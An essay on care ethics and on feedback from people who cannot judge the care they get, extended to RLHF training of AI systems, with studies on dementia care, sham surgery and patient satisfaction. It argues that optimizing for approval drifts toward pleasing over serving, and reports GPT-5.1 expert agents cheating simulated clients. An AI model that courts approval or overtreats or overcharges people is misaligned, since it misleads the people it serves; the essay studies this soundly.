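# Feedback from people who cannot judge the care they receive, in care ethics and in AI

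## What care ethics says about the response of the person cared for

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships in which one person depends on another, as an infant depends on a parent, a patient on a nurse, or a pupil on a teacher. It took shape in the 1980s, largely in the work of women who thought that established moral theories had neglected these relationships. Kantians ask which universal principle an act falls under, and utilitarians ask how much good it produces overall. Care ethicists ask what a particular person needs and how well someone else attends to it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, the field began mainly with the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. Gilligan had studied under Lawrence Kohlberg, whose scale of moral development put reasoning from universal principles at the top,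 and on which girls scored lower than boys. She argued that the scale overlooked an equally mature way of reasoning that focuses on relationships. Later, the political scientist Joan Tronto applied care ethics to politics and institutions, and the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay applied it to the care of people with severe disabilities.

Noddings, Tronto and Kittay treat the response of the person cared for as part of the care, whereas most moral theories give the beneficiary of a good act no role. Response here has a broad sense and covers anything the carer can notice in that person following the care, from a smile to a written complaint. The three differ over what the response is for, and this matters most when the person cannot tell whether the care did any good, as with an infant, a patient seeing a specialist, or someone who relies on an AI system that knows far more than they do.

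### What the cared-for contributes

*Caring* (Noddings, 1984) gives the strictest account. The carer must show engrossment, a receptive attention to how things are for the other person, and motivational displacement, a shift of the carer's own energy towards that person's projects. A carer W and a person X are in a caring relation if and only if W cares for X in this way and X recognises that W does. X recognises the care by receiving it honestly, without hiding from it or denying it. If X does not, W has to admit that the relation is not a caring one, even if she did everything right. X may be paranoid, for example, and perhaps nothing she could do would reach him.

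Noddings recognizes that it sounds odd to make one person's caring depend on another person's reaction. She compares caring to teaching, which some philosophers say has not happened unless somebody has learned. *Two Concepts of Caring* (Noddings, 1999) describes schools where students complain that nobody cares, although their teachers, on any fair inspection, care a great deal. Noddings gives the teachers moral credit as individuals but holds that the relation has failed, and she suggests calling this a no-fault failure.

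Noddings asks little of the cared-for, who does not have to be grateful or say anything. In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) mentions a pupil who goes back to a project with new energy, asks another question, or only smiles and nods. In her 1984 book, visible delight or healthy growth is enough, so infants can meet the requirement too. The book also describes two children who come home late for dinner to a worried mother. One sees the worry at once, apologises and pours out the story of his afternoon. The other apologises too and explains about the traffic. Neither has behaved badly, but the mother learns from the first child what he is after and what pleases him, and Noddings points out that this makes him easier to care for.

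Tronto is more interested in whether the care dealt with the need than in whether a relation exists. In *Care*, a chapter of her 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, she divides the process into four phases. Caring about is noticing a need, taking care of is assuming responsibility for it, and care-giving is the hands-on work. In the last phase, care-receiving, the carer finds out how the care went. Tronto described this phase as the only way to know whether the care had met the need, because a carer can see the need correctly and still choose a way of meeting it that causes new problems. By 2013, in passages that Bennett (2023) quotes in *Degrees of Care*, she had made explicit that some receivers cannot respond and that other people on the scene may be able to judge the care for them. The phase also has no natural end, because when one need goes away, another tends to emerge.

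Tronto was also wary of treating the receiver's opinion as the measure of care. *Creating Caring Institutions* (Tronto, 2010) discusses the patient-satisfaction surveys that hospitals borrowed from business. These surveys treat the patient as a consumer who has adequate information and can choose sensibly, which may not be true of hospital patients. The nursing questionnaires she discusses accept answers only from the patient, although relatives may have noticed as much or more. She concludes that satisfying people may not be the same as caring for them adequately. But one of her seven warning signs of a bad institution is that staff exclude care receivers from judging their own care for lacking expertise, and treat any suggestion from them as obstruction. She argues that institutions need a standing place where carers and receivers can argue about what the needs are.

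Kittay writes as the mother of Sesha, who does not speak or read and cannot walk without help. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2011) writes that care takes skill from the carer and "uptake" from the cared-for. The carer must offer something the person cared for can take up, and provisions that do not suit them are not care. She applies the point to able adults too, because they also meet as unequals when one of them is ill or faces experts with more knowledge and power.

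In her 2019 book *Learning from My Daughter*, Kittay draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between task words, such as "hunt" and "treat", and achievement words, such as "find" and "cure". A doctor can treat a patient for months, but she has cured him only if he is well. Kittay holds that "care", in its full moral sense, is an achievement word like "cure". If someone kindly waters a plant with a clear liquid that turns out to be vinegar, and the plant dies, Kittay expects most people to agree that this was not care. Ryle added that people can usually say offhand what they are trying to do, but may have to find out whether they have done it. If Kittay is right about the word, a carer cannot tell from her good will alone that she has cared for anybody, and has to check the result.

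The response a carer should look for depends on the person being cared for. In a 2016 interview, published as Potma's *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, Kittay said that an unconscious person's body can take up care, even though the person cannot do so consciously. When the person is conscious, uptake means that they in some way endorse what the carer does. Kittay described how Sesha's caregiver, Peggy, was trying to get Sesha through exercises prescribed by a therapist. Sesha paid no attention. Peggy eventually followed her eyes and saw that she was watching a leaf fall. For Kittay, good carers pay this kind of attention, and it separates care from "maternalism", the confidence that one already knows what is good for the other person.

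Kittay concedes that children are a difficult case. A parent often cannot know what the child would want and acts in the hope that he will be thankful later. If he never is, Kittay says, perhaps it was not care. In Noddings's account, by contrast, "Some day you'll thank me for this" is what a certain kind of conscientious teacher says, one who works hard to meet the needs she assumes her pupils have but never asks about the needs they express. Both philosophers want the carer to answer to the cared-for. But thanks that arrive twenty years later, even if they settle whether the parent cared, come too late to change anything she did.

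### Completing and informing

Bennett, a researcher in education at University College London, distinguishes two functions of the response in these accounts. It completes the care, meaning that the act doesn't count as care without it, and it informs the carer, so that the next attempt goes better. In easy cases, one response does both. When a nurse turns a patient onto his side and he relaxes, he has received the care and she knows that the position suits him.

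A response can inform the carer without completing the care. A patient who complains that a dressing is too tight has not accepted the care in its present form, but he has told the nurse what to fix. The reverse is also possible, at least in theory. Noddings considered adding to her definition a condition that the carer be aware of the cared-for's recognition, but decided against it because she thought an attentive carer already feels the care being received. Taken alone, then, her definition would cover a son who privately recognises his father's care but never shows it, and the father would learn nothing. Elsewhere in the book, Noddings insists that the cared-for must respond somehow, which suggests that she wanted the response both to complete the care and to inform the carer, and did not much mind which clause covered each requirement.

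A response also keeps carers going. Noddings contrasts a baby who watches his mother's face and returns her smiles with another who looks across the room. Their mother admits that she enjoys the responsive one more. Parents wear out when their infants cannot respond normally. The response affects whether care continues, but only indirectly whether it improves, because a carer might be sustained by smiles without learning from them what to change.

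### Bennett's objection

Bennett argues against the view that the response of the person cared for completes the care. He states this view as the claim that A has cared for B if and only if B recognises A's actions as caring. Noddings clearly holds it, and Bennett thinks Kittay does too, because he reads her "taking up" as recognition. Kittay had counted Tronto as an ally, but Bennett argues that Tronto does not hold the view. Tronto judges care by how well its four phases fit together, and care with a weak fourth phase is worse but still care.

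Bennett uses Kittay's own comparison with medicine against her. Doctors can cure a coma patient's pneumonia even if he stays in the coma and recognises nothing. If "care" works like "cure", then care does not require recognition either. Bennett doubts the comparison anyway, because a cure removes the need for treatment and most caring has no such end point.

Kittay could have replied with what she said to Potma about the unconscious body taking up care. That reply is fair, but it gives "uptake" two meanings. If a patient's lungs clear, that is evidence that the care did him good, but not that he recognised or endorsed anything. The word then covers both benefit (whether care served the person) and approval (whether he responds favourably to it), and in people who cannot judge their care, one can occur without the other.

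Bennett's other case comes from Noddings's own book. Noddings describes a person who does not feel cared for but responds as though he did, interpreting everything the carer does as charitably as possible. She calls this ethical heroism. She also notes a less admirable version, in which a self-centred person acts the part of the cared-for because it suits him. Bennett asks how the carer can tell whether the other person really feels cared for, since she may have failed completely and his kindness may hide it from her. People often feign gratitude to spare the feelings of someone who has made an effort.

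The case of the polite patient seems to be a weaker objection to Noddings's definition than Bennett suggests. She says herself that such a relation is not one of genuine caring, and a feigned response is not recognition, so the biconditional gives the answer she wants. Whereas the coma patient raises a problem for the idea that a response completes care, the polite patient raises one for the idea that a response informs the carer, and that problem remains however care is defined.

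Bennett proposes degrees of care instead of a yes-or-no question. There can be care, good care and optimal care, which is the best that anyone could have managed in the circumstances. He objects to the stricter view, on which unrecognised help is not care, partly because it leaves little more to say about such help. If the help counts as middling care, we can ask how to do better.

### What is left for the response to do

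If Bennett is right, the response of the person cared for can still inform the carer, whether or not unrecognised help counts as care. He never disputes this, and writes that when care leaves a need unmet, there is an opportunity to improve. But the response now serves as evidence, so it can be false. When recognition was what made an act care, the cared-for could not be wrong about it in any way that mattered to the definition, because his recognition was the fact in question. Bennett allows in a footnote that the cared-for could be mistaken about his own needs, which is a central difficulty if the carer relies on his response for information.

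Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, argues against Kittay that the care receiver's endorsement does not reliably distinguish good care from bad. He adds that it does not effectively protect people from paternalistic abuse, though that protection was Kittay's reason for requiring it. He would replace it with an objective standard, tempered by the attentiveness and respect that care ethicists value. One of Kittay's own cases supports his argument. A person may see that his carer is sincerely trying, know that the attempt will not meet his need, and still respond warmly because he gains something from the carer's good will. A carer who mistakes that warmth for a sign of success will repeat the same inadequate care.

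A carer also needs more information from the response when care is judged by degree rather than as complete or incomplete. A nod could be enough to show her that her care reached the person. To improve it, she has to know how far it fell short and in what respect. She can't learn that from a nod, whether she takes it as a sign of the person's state, an acceptance of the help or a verdict on its quality. She may find better evidence elsewhere, as the doctors did in the patient's lungs, or get it from observers who stand in for the person.

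The person cared for can also fit their response to what the carer seems to want, without anyone meaning to deceive. Noddings retells a classroom scene recorded by the educator John Holt. A teacher held up a black rod of length seven and a blue rod of length nine, and asked what fraction the blue was of the black. A capable girl named Barbara said seven-ninths. When the teacher hesitated, Barbara went red, stared at the teacher rather than the rods, and said nine-sevenths, which is correct. Holt saw nothing to suggest that she knew why her first answer was wrong. A teacher who listened only to the answers would have concluded that the lesson was going well.

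### When the dependent is also the designer

Developers of AI systems face this problem in a form care ethicists did not have in mind, because developers use people's responses to correct their systems. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly or prefer. In the usual version, raters compare answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what a rater would choose. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, and developers then train the original model towards answers that score well. The basic procedure does not separately check whether an answer served the person who asked for it.

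RLHF depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight methods still rely on human judgment, but they are meant to help people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. For instance, one model might point out errors in another's work, or two models might argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Developers may also break a long task into steps short enough for a person to check.

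Designers normally know more about the job than the thing they are designing does. An engineer testing a thermostat, for example, has her own thermometer. In human care, too, the person who makes the corrections has the knowledge. A nurse gives a child an injection despite the child's screams because she knows what it is for. Noddings says that a teacher has to see the subject through the pupil's eyes as well as her own, while the pupil sees only what the teacher presents to him. When an AI system is more capable than the people who train it, the human designer is in the pupil's position. She keeps the authority to correct the system, but she sees the task as the system presents it. RLHF in its basic form also has nobody who, like the nurse, knows enough to overrule the response, and training strengthens whatever the raters prefer. This leaves open what the response can correct if the person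 cared for cannot judge the care.

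## How a response corrects care, and what it must carry

Even an honest response reaches the carer at the end of a series of events, any of which can go wrong. Suppose a man with a sore knee sees a physiotherapist. He needs a stronger thigh muscle, so she prescribes exercises, which affect the muscle over two months. He perceives part of that effect, mainly that his leg is stiff the morning after he exercises. At the next appointment he tells her that the exercises hurt. She has to interpret the complaint, which could mean that the exercises are wrong for him or only that they are hard. Then she changes what she does, perhaps by cutting the repetitions, and the loop begins again.

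### Where the loop breaks

She may be mistaken about what he needs. A worn hip can cause pain in the knee, and if his does, he may enjoy the sessions and praise her even though she is treating the wrong joint. Noddings's advice to attend to expressed needs would not help, because the need he expressed was about his knee.

The patient may also not follow the treatment as the carer intended. If he does half the exercises, or does them badly, his next report is about a treatment she never prescribed. The effect may also be slow, or hard to separate from other causes, since some sore knees get better by themselves. Bennett raises this difficulty against Noddings, who counts a person's vigorous pursuit of his own projects as a response to care. He asks how the carer could tell that her care had caused it. Bennett suggests Noddings might reply that the carer has at least contributed to a setting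 in which things went well. That may be enough to call it care, but it is a poor guide to what to do next week, because the carer would keep doing whatever she was doing when he improved, whether or not it had helped.

The man feels the stiffness but not the muscle getting stronger, so he could sincerely report that the treatment has made him worse even though it is working.

A patient may also keep quiet about what he does perceive, out of politeness or fear of annoying someone he relies on. Or he may stop coming, and the appointment book won't show whether he recovered or gave up.

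Even if the person cared for responds, the carer can misread him. Noddings warns that people tend to ask how they would feel in the other person's place instead of how that person feels. Even carers who avoid this mistake often don't know him well enough to understand his feelings correctly. In the classroom, Noddings's remedy is to have pupils think aloud and to listen while they work together. A teacher who hears the same error in several groups knows that her explanation failed and has some idea where.

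Finally, a carer can understand the response and still be unable to act on it. Noddings describes a teacher who learns that a pupil hates school, and mathematics most of all. The teacher can put the subject aside for a while and talk with him about other things, but her job is to teach mathematics, and she has a room full of other pupils.

Fixing one step in the feedback process does little for a failure at another. An anonymous questionnaire may help a patient who is afraid to complain, but not one who feels only the stiffness. Noddings's advice on listening mostly helps the carer interpret what the patient expresses. If the physiotherapist followed it, she would hear more about the stiffness but still nothing about the muscle.

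### Sign, acceptance and verdict

She could, however, test the muscle herself. Its strength is a sign, meaning a change in the person's condition or behaviour, and she can observe it whether or not he has. A passage in *Feminist Ethics*, a chapter of the textbook *Introduction to Ethics*, shows how much a carer can learn from signs alone. A parent asks her crying baby whether he has a pain. She doesn't expect an answer in words, but asking makes her go quiet and watch for him to draw up a knee, toss his head or suck his fist.

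The cared-for can give signs as long as care can affect him. Even the unconscious patient in Kittay's interview with Potma, whose body takes up care, can give them. All the skill has to come from the carer, who must know what a drawn-up knee means and what a healthy baby would do instead.

Acceptance is a willingness to go along with the care. The man with the sore knee accepts his treatment when he does the exercises and comes back for more, and a child accepts lunch when he opens his mouth for the spoon. A carer can learn from a person's acceptance only if that person notices what she is doing and could refuse it. Kittay's daughter Sesha withheld acceptance when she ignored her exercises. Her caregiver could learn from this that Sesha had no interest in the exercises just then, but not whether they would have done her good. A dependent's acceptance is less informative, because someone who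 relies on the carer and cannot easily do without her may go along with mediocre care for lack of any other.

A verdict is a judgement of how good the care was. To judge soundly, the person must know roughly what the carer did and what came of it, and have some idea of what better or worse care would have achieved. A baby who settles after a feed and cries again two hours later gives his parents evidence of whether the feed worked and whether he needs another. He can't judge how well they are feeding him, because he would have to compare his diet with one he never had.

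Only the verdict requires an ability to judge care, so people who lack that ability can still correct their carers, as infants do all day. But a response can sound like a verdict when the person giving it lacks the knowledge to make one. When a patient who could not tell a good diagnosis from a bad one says that his doctor is excellent, he is reporting that she put him at ease and that he would see her again. This is useful to know, but it expresses acceptance. If the doctor takes it as a verdict on her diagnosis, she is misled, even though he was sincere. The same applies when someone gives a thumbs-up to an AI system's answer on a subject he doesn't know.

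### What approval is worth as evidence

A small model with invented numbers makes this more precise. Suppose that every act of care either serves the person or does not, and that he either approves of it or does not. Let s be the share of acts that serve him, h the chance that he approves when the act has served him, and f the chance that he approves when it has not. The overall chance of approval is then

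P(approve) = hs + f(1 − s) = f + (h − f)s.

If s = 0.5, h = 0.9 and f = 0.3, he approves 60% of the time. Acts that both served him and won his approval make up 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, of the total, so his approval raises the probability that the act served him from 0.5 to 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. If he doesn't approve, the probability drops to 0.05/0.40 = 0.125. With these numbers, the carer learns more from a complaint than from praise, because people she has served well rarely complain.

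If h and f are equal, approval changes nothing. When a patient approves 90% of the time whether or not the treatment helped, his approval leaves the probability that he was served at 0.5. If f is larger than h, approval counts against the care. With h = 0.5 and f = 0.7, it lowers that probability from 0.5 to about 0.42. A carer could still learn from the response by treating approval as evidence against the care, but only if she knew that f was larger than h.

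Collecting more responses does not solve the problem. An approval rate of 70% fits a carer who serves 80% of people, with h = 0.8 and f = 0.3, but it also fits one who serves only half, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.5. Ten thousand ratings would measure the 70% precisely without distinguishing these two carers. To tell them apart, somebody has to find out independently, in at least some cases, whether the care served the person. Computer scientists have a formal theory of this ambiguity for raters who see only part of what an AI system did, but simple arithmetic can show what happens to a carer who learns from approval alone.

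Suppose one adviser is plain but usually right, and her clients can often tell when she is wrong. Another is polished and pleases nearly everyone, but is right half the time.

| Adviser | Clients served (s) | Approve if served (h) | Approve if not served (f) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Polished | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Plain, and never wrong | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 80% |

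An adviser who tries different ways of working and keeps whatever wins more approval will end up like the polished one, even if she doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If the plain adviser stopped making mistakes, she would reach 80% approval and still get less than the polished adviser, who is wrong half the time. In the formula, approval rises with real improvement at the rate h − f, so when the plain adviser serves ten more clients in a hundred well, about five more approve. When the polished adviser improves by the same amount, her clients don't notice, so approval gives her no reason to become more accurate.

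Both h and f depend on the carer's conduct as well as on facts about the client, such as how observant he is. A confident manner can raise f, and so can an explanation that feels clearer than it is. A doctor lowers f when she tells a patient that his fever should be gone by Thursday, and to ring if it isn't, because this gives him a way to notice that the treatment failed. She'll probably get more complaints than a colleague who only reassures, and she can learn more from each one.

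Research on teaching has found a case similar to that of the two advisers. *On Students' (Mis)judgments of Learning and Teaching Effectiveness* (Carpenter, Witherby and Tauber, 2020) reviews evidence that fluent, enthusiastic teaching that asks little effort of students often inflates their estimates of how much they have learned, without always increasing what they learn. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared passive lectures with active learning in a randomised experiment, using the same course materials for both. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less, which the researchers attribute partly to the extra mental effort. Like the man with the sore knee, the students perceived the effort much more clearly than its result. A college that kept whichever method made students feel they had learned more would have kept the lectures. The researchers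 advise teachers to correct the misperception and describe a case where this succeeded, so a teacher can apparently make students' feedback more accurate as well as less.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (2024) reports a trial in which medical students felt they had learned more in the active session. The paper suggests that advanced students may be better judges of their own learning, but that the subject matter could also explain the difference. The first explanation would fit the model, since better judges have a wider gap between h and f. But students with stronger academic records did not respond differently from the rest. The questions also covered enjoyment and the instructor, so the result could reflect how much these students liked the session rather than how well they judged their learning.

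### When the client finds out

The model so far leaves out time. A client may discover how good a service is before using it, some time afterwards, or never, and economists classify goods on this basis. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can inspect beforehand, from experience goods, whose quality he discovers by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes and wine, respectively, as examples. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, such as repairs, whose quality the buyer may remain unsure of even after using them.

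In care, the distinction is more useful when applied to single qualities than to whole services. The man with the sore knee can see before he books whether the clinic is near his house and what it charges. After two months he knows whether the knee still hurts. He may never know whether he needed the exercises or would have recovered just as fast by resting. Whether he needed them is a credence quality, which a client cannot check even after using the service.

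If the client can check a quality in advance, his response can correct the care immediately, because he can refuse or ask for something else before any harm is done. If he can judge it only through use, his response can help only on the next occasion, provided there is one and the carer is still there to hear it. Noddings wanted teachers to stay with a class for three years instead of one, so that they would have time to build trust and know what their pupils had already studied. This would also let a teacher see in the second year how her lessons from the first had turned out. The client's verdict on a credence quality corrects nothing, because it is the same whether the care was good or bad.

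How much the client finds out also depends on the kind of mistake. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes undertreatment, where the client gets too little to solve his problem, from overtreatment, where he gets an expensive remedy when a cheap one would have worked. He can see afterwards whether the problem is still there, but if it has gone, he can't tell whether he got the right treatment or too much. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) likewise notes that a customer can typically judge whether a service was sufficient but not whether it was necessary.

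In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, Winand Emons gives examples of how people can be satisfied with work they didn't need. New brake shoes work equally well whether the garage replaced faulty ones or replaced good ones too early. A patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels fine. Complaints can mislead too, since a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may start to hurt even though the dentist missed nothing.

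This lopsidedness can push even a well-meaning carer in one direction. Suppose a doctor adjusts her prescriptions to what she hears from patients. Patients whose infections return tell her that she gave them too little, while those who would have recovered without antibiotics thank her. Every correction she gets is a reason to prescribe more. She may believe that she is learning from experience, but she is learning only about undertreatment.

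Letting the client check more does not always solve this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a dishonest garage whose customer pays only if his car runs afterwards, but cannot see what the mechanic did. The garage will make the small repair and charge for a large one, which they call overcharging. If the customer asks for the old parts, he can verify which repair he got. A garage that still wants to cheat him, and earns more on the large repair, will then do the large repair whether or not the car needs it. He may get overtreatment instead of overcharging, unless he knows enough about cars to see that the old part was fine.

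Economists have studied doctors, mechanics and taxi drivers in this light, and lately AI systems. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of the language model GPT-5.1 play four experts and four clients. Each client had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and the cheap treatment solved only the small one. The longer version ran for sixteen rounds, and after each one the clients learned what they had gained or lost. Experts who were not told to consider others kept trying to cheat throughout. Clients mostly looked for low prices and ignored the incentives those prices gave the experts.

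In some markets, clients could recognise an expert they had dealt with before. This often reduced undertreatment slightly and increased overtreatment, as one would expect if clients punish only the failures they can see. But it also tended to reduce overcharging, which they couldn't see, and all these effects were small, so support for that explanation is weak at best. The experts' objectives mattered much more. Experts whose instructions favoured the total gain of everyone in the market rarely cheated, whatever the clients noticed. These were simulated clients in a simple game, and human clients may do better, but getting feedback every round did not let these clients make the experts honest.

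Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, points out that when people use a language model as their main source of expert knowledge, the model becomes an expert whose expertise they cannot adequately evaluate. Much of what they ask for has some qualities they can judge immediately, some they can judge only after using it, and some they may never be able to judge. Someone who asks for a piece of software can see immediately whether the explanation is clear and polite, and he finds out whether the program works when he runs it, but he may never learn that it stores his customers' passwords carelessly. If he rates the answer as soon as he has read it, his rating reflects only the explanation.

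## How human carers manage when the cared-for cannot judge

A baby cannot compare his diet with one he never had, but a nurse can compare his growth with that of other children. She weighs him every few weeks and marks the result on a chart based on the weights of thousands of healthy children. If he drops well below the line he had been following, she looks into his feeding, even if he seems content and his parents think all is well.

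People with profound cognitive disabilities or advanced dementia also give signs but often cannot give a sound verdict on their care, so their carers have to learn what they can from the signs. Competent adults who consult doctors or dentists, by contrast, give verdicts freely but often lack the knowledge to support them.

### Learning to read signs

Between weighings, parents rely on quicker but less certain evidence. A cry shows that something is wrong but gives little clue to what it is, so they try a feed, then a clean nappy, then a darker room, and see what stops it. A hungry baby turns towards the breast and sucks his hands, and when he has had enough he turns his head away. During play, he looks at a face while he is interested and looks aside when it gets too much. Parents see these signs within minutes, so they can make many small corrections in a day. But a quiet baby may still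 be hungry. A dummy will settle him for a while, and parents who went only by the crying might think they had solved the problem until his weight showed otherwise at the next weighing.

A chart is less useful to the carers of an adult with a profound cognitive disability, since there may be few people similar enough to compare her with, so they depend more on knowing her. When Kittay's daughter Sesha ignored her exercises, she could have been tired, in pain or bored. Her caregiver Peggy discovered that she was watching a falling leaf only by following her eyes. A stranger on a first shift would probably have missed the leaf and thought Sesha uncooperative. Kittay told Potma that a heading in her 1999 book *Love's Labor* (not my way, your way, Sesha) comes from this episode, which had informed her thinking ever since.

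Care homes can't count on carers knowing residents that well, because staff come and go. Researchers have therefore tried to turn what an attentive carer notices into a checklist, especially for pain. *Pain in dementia* reports wide agreement that pain shows in a person's face, voice, movement and posture, although the many scales differ over which signs to look for in each. With PAINAD, one of the best established scales, an observer gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, sounds of distress, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to comfort.

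Other scales have the carer provoke signs of pain instead of waiting for them. *Does paracetamol improve quality of life, discomfort, pain and neuropsychiatric symptoms*, a placebo-controlled trial in advanced dementia, used one such scale, MOBID-2. During morning care, a nurse moved the resident's hands, arms and legs, turned him onto each side and sat him on the edge of the bed. She rated his pain from his face, his sounds and his attempts to protect himself, and also took into account what she had seen over the past week. A score of 3 or more out of 10 counted as clinically significant pain.

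Nobody can check such a score against the pain itself, so researchers validate the scales indirectly, often beginning by having two observers score the same person. *Measures to assess commonly experienced symptoms for people with dementia* reports two studies in which observers using PAINAD agreed closely. In a third, agreement was 0.80 while residents were moving but only 0.24 while they were at rest, where 1 is perfect agreement. A person lying still gives observers few signs to score, and may be lying still because it hurts to move. Even close agreement doesn't show that the observers are right, because both may be mistaking fear for pain. Comparing one scale with another has the same weakness.

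A better check uses residents who can still say whether they hurt. *Low back pain in older adults* reports that in 69 to 80% of cases, observers using a scale called NOPPAIN agreed with residents' own reports of whether they were in pain. A carer who uses the scale on someone who can no longer speak has to assume that a grimace means the same in him as it did in people who could explain theirs. If the score falls after he is given a painkiller, that supports the assumption, but researchers have yet to test whether scores on many of the scales respond to change at all.

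The evidence for these scales is thin. *Invariance of the PAINAD Scale Between the Black and White Residents* cites a 2014 review of 28 pain tools for people with dementia, none of which had sufficient evidence of reliability and validity. Yet *Pain in dementia* reports that nursing homes managed pain better when they introduced any systematic assessment with such scales. Perhaps even a poor scale helps because staff have to look for pain to fill it in. Staff still have to act on what they see, and *Measuring what matters* cites an estimate that a quarter of nursing home residents with suspected pain get no treatment for it. Residents with dementia are about 20% less likely to get treatment than those without.

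### Asking someone who knows the person

Quality of life is harder to observe than pain, so when a person with dementia can no longer fill in a questionnaire about it, researchers ask a proxy, usually a relative or staff member, to fill it in instead. To find out how good proxies are, researchers compare their answers with those of people with dementia who can still answer for themselves.

Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, pooled 96 studies comparing people's ratings of their own quality of life with ratings by proxies. On almost every questionnaire, proxies rated the person's quality of life lower than the person did. The gap was about half a standard deviation when proxies gave their own opinion and about a quarter when they tried to answer as the person would. In one of the studies, carers of people with dementia answered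 both ways, on a scale from 13 to 52. The people with dementia gave themselves 34.7 on average. Their carers gave them 29.5 from their own point of view and 32.1 when they tried to predict the person's answer.

People with dementia and their carers disagree partly because they compare the present with different things. Engel and colleagues cite interviews in which people with dementia compared themselves with their peers, while carers compared them with their former selves. A daughter who remembers her father running a business may see mostly what he has lost, while he looks at the other people in the day room and thinks he is doing all right. Neither seems mistaken, but a carer who acts on the daughter's view will try to change things that don't trouble him.

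The gap also grows with the severity of the dementia. Among proxies giving their own opinion, it rose from 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia to 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe, although the last figure is based on only four comparisons. The person's judgement may be failing, or distress may be affecting the relatives' judgement, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap. This is a problem because carers most need a proxy when dementia is severe, which is also when researchers are least able to check one.

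Proxies also disagree among themselves. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (2017) and found that staff and relatives gave the same overall ratings on average. In *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia* (2019), the same group compared 1,056 pairs of staff and relative ratings from 86 English care homes and found a correlation of only 0.35 between the two. So staff and relatives can agree on how a home's residents are doing overall but disagree about which of them are doing badly, which carers need to know to help them. Staff also gave higher ratings in homes with fewer staff per resident. Residents are unlikely to live better in those homes, and it is more likely that hard-pressed staff have got used to lower standards.

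### Patients who can speak for themselves

A competent adult can say whether his knee hurts less after an operation, but not whether the operation is the reason. Around 2000, surgeons who treated arthritic knees by arthroscopy, a form of keyhole surgery, couldn't tell either. American surgeons were performing the procedure on such knees more than 650,000 times a year, at about $5,000 each. In studies without a control group, about half the patients reported relief, though nobody could explain how the procedure produced it.

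Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues (2002), in *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, randomly assigned 180 patients at a veterans' hospital in Houston to one of three groups. In the first, the surgeon washed out the joint with at least ten litres of fluid. In the second, he also shaved rough cartilage and trimmed torn tissue (débridement). The 60 patients in the third group had a sham operation. The surgeon made three one-centimetre cuts, asked for all his instruments, moved the knee about and had saline splashed to sound like a real operation, but put nothing into the joint. He kept these patients in the operating room for as long as a real débridement takes. The nurses who looked after the patients overnight did not know which procedure each had received.

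The patients did not know whether their knee surgery was real or a sham either. Two weeks later, 13.8% of the sham group guessed that they had had the sham, as did 13.2% of those who had had real surgery. After two years, on a pain scale from 0 to 100 where higher is worse, the sham group averaged 51.6, the group whose knees were washed out 53.7, and the débridement group 51.4. The débridement patients were slower than the sham patients in a timed test of walking and climbing stairs at two weeks and again at one year. With so many comparisons, a few such differences could be chance. Nearly all the patients were men, one surgeon did all the operations, and 44% of eligible patients declined to take part, so the result may not hold for every arthritic knee.

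The trial still relied mainly on what patients said about their pain. Their reports had been sincere all along, and probably accurate about how the knee felt. Surgeons had drawn the wrong conclusion from them because they had never heard from similar patients who had gone through everything except the surgery. Even a skilled second surgeon watching each operation could not have supplied that comparison. The researchers needed random assignment, secrecy and an outcome that patients could feel. They also needed the surgeon's cooperation, because only he could perform the sham convincingly.

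Hospitals and insurers rarely have a sham group for comparison, but they have many satisfaction surveys. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed 51,946 American adults who had answered five questions about their care. Four were about how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and the fifth was for an overall score out of ten. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, allowing for differences in age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

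In the following year, the most satisfied patients spent 8.8% more on health care and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. Among the 36,428 participants with mortality data, 1,396 died over an average follow-up of about four years. The most satisfied were 26% more likely to die at any given time (confidence interval 5% to 53%). Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that don't help them and occasionally harm them. They also considered that seriously ill people may rely on their doctors more and so appreciate them more. But when they excluded people in poor health with several chronic diseases, the difference in mortality grew to 44%.

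*Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012), a letter to the same journal, suggested several reasons why the method could have produced the result. Members of the original team later re-examined the question in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), using data on 92,952 people. When they adjusted only for social and demographic differences, satisfied patients were no more likely to die than dissatisfied ones. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied had 57% higher odds of dying during the two-year survey, but this association held only for women.

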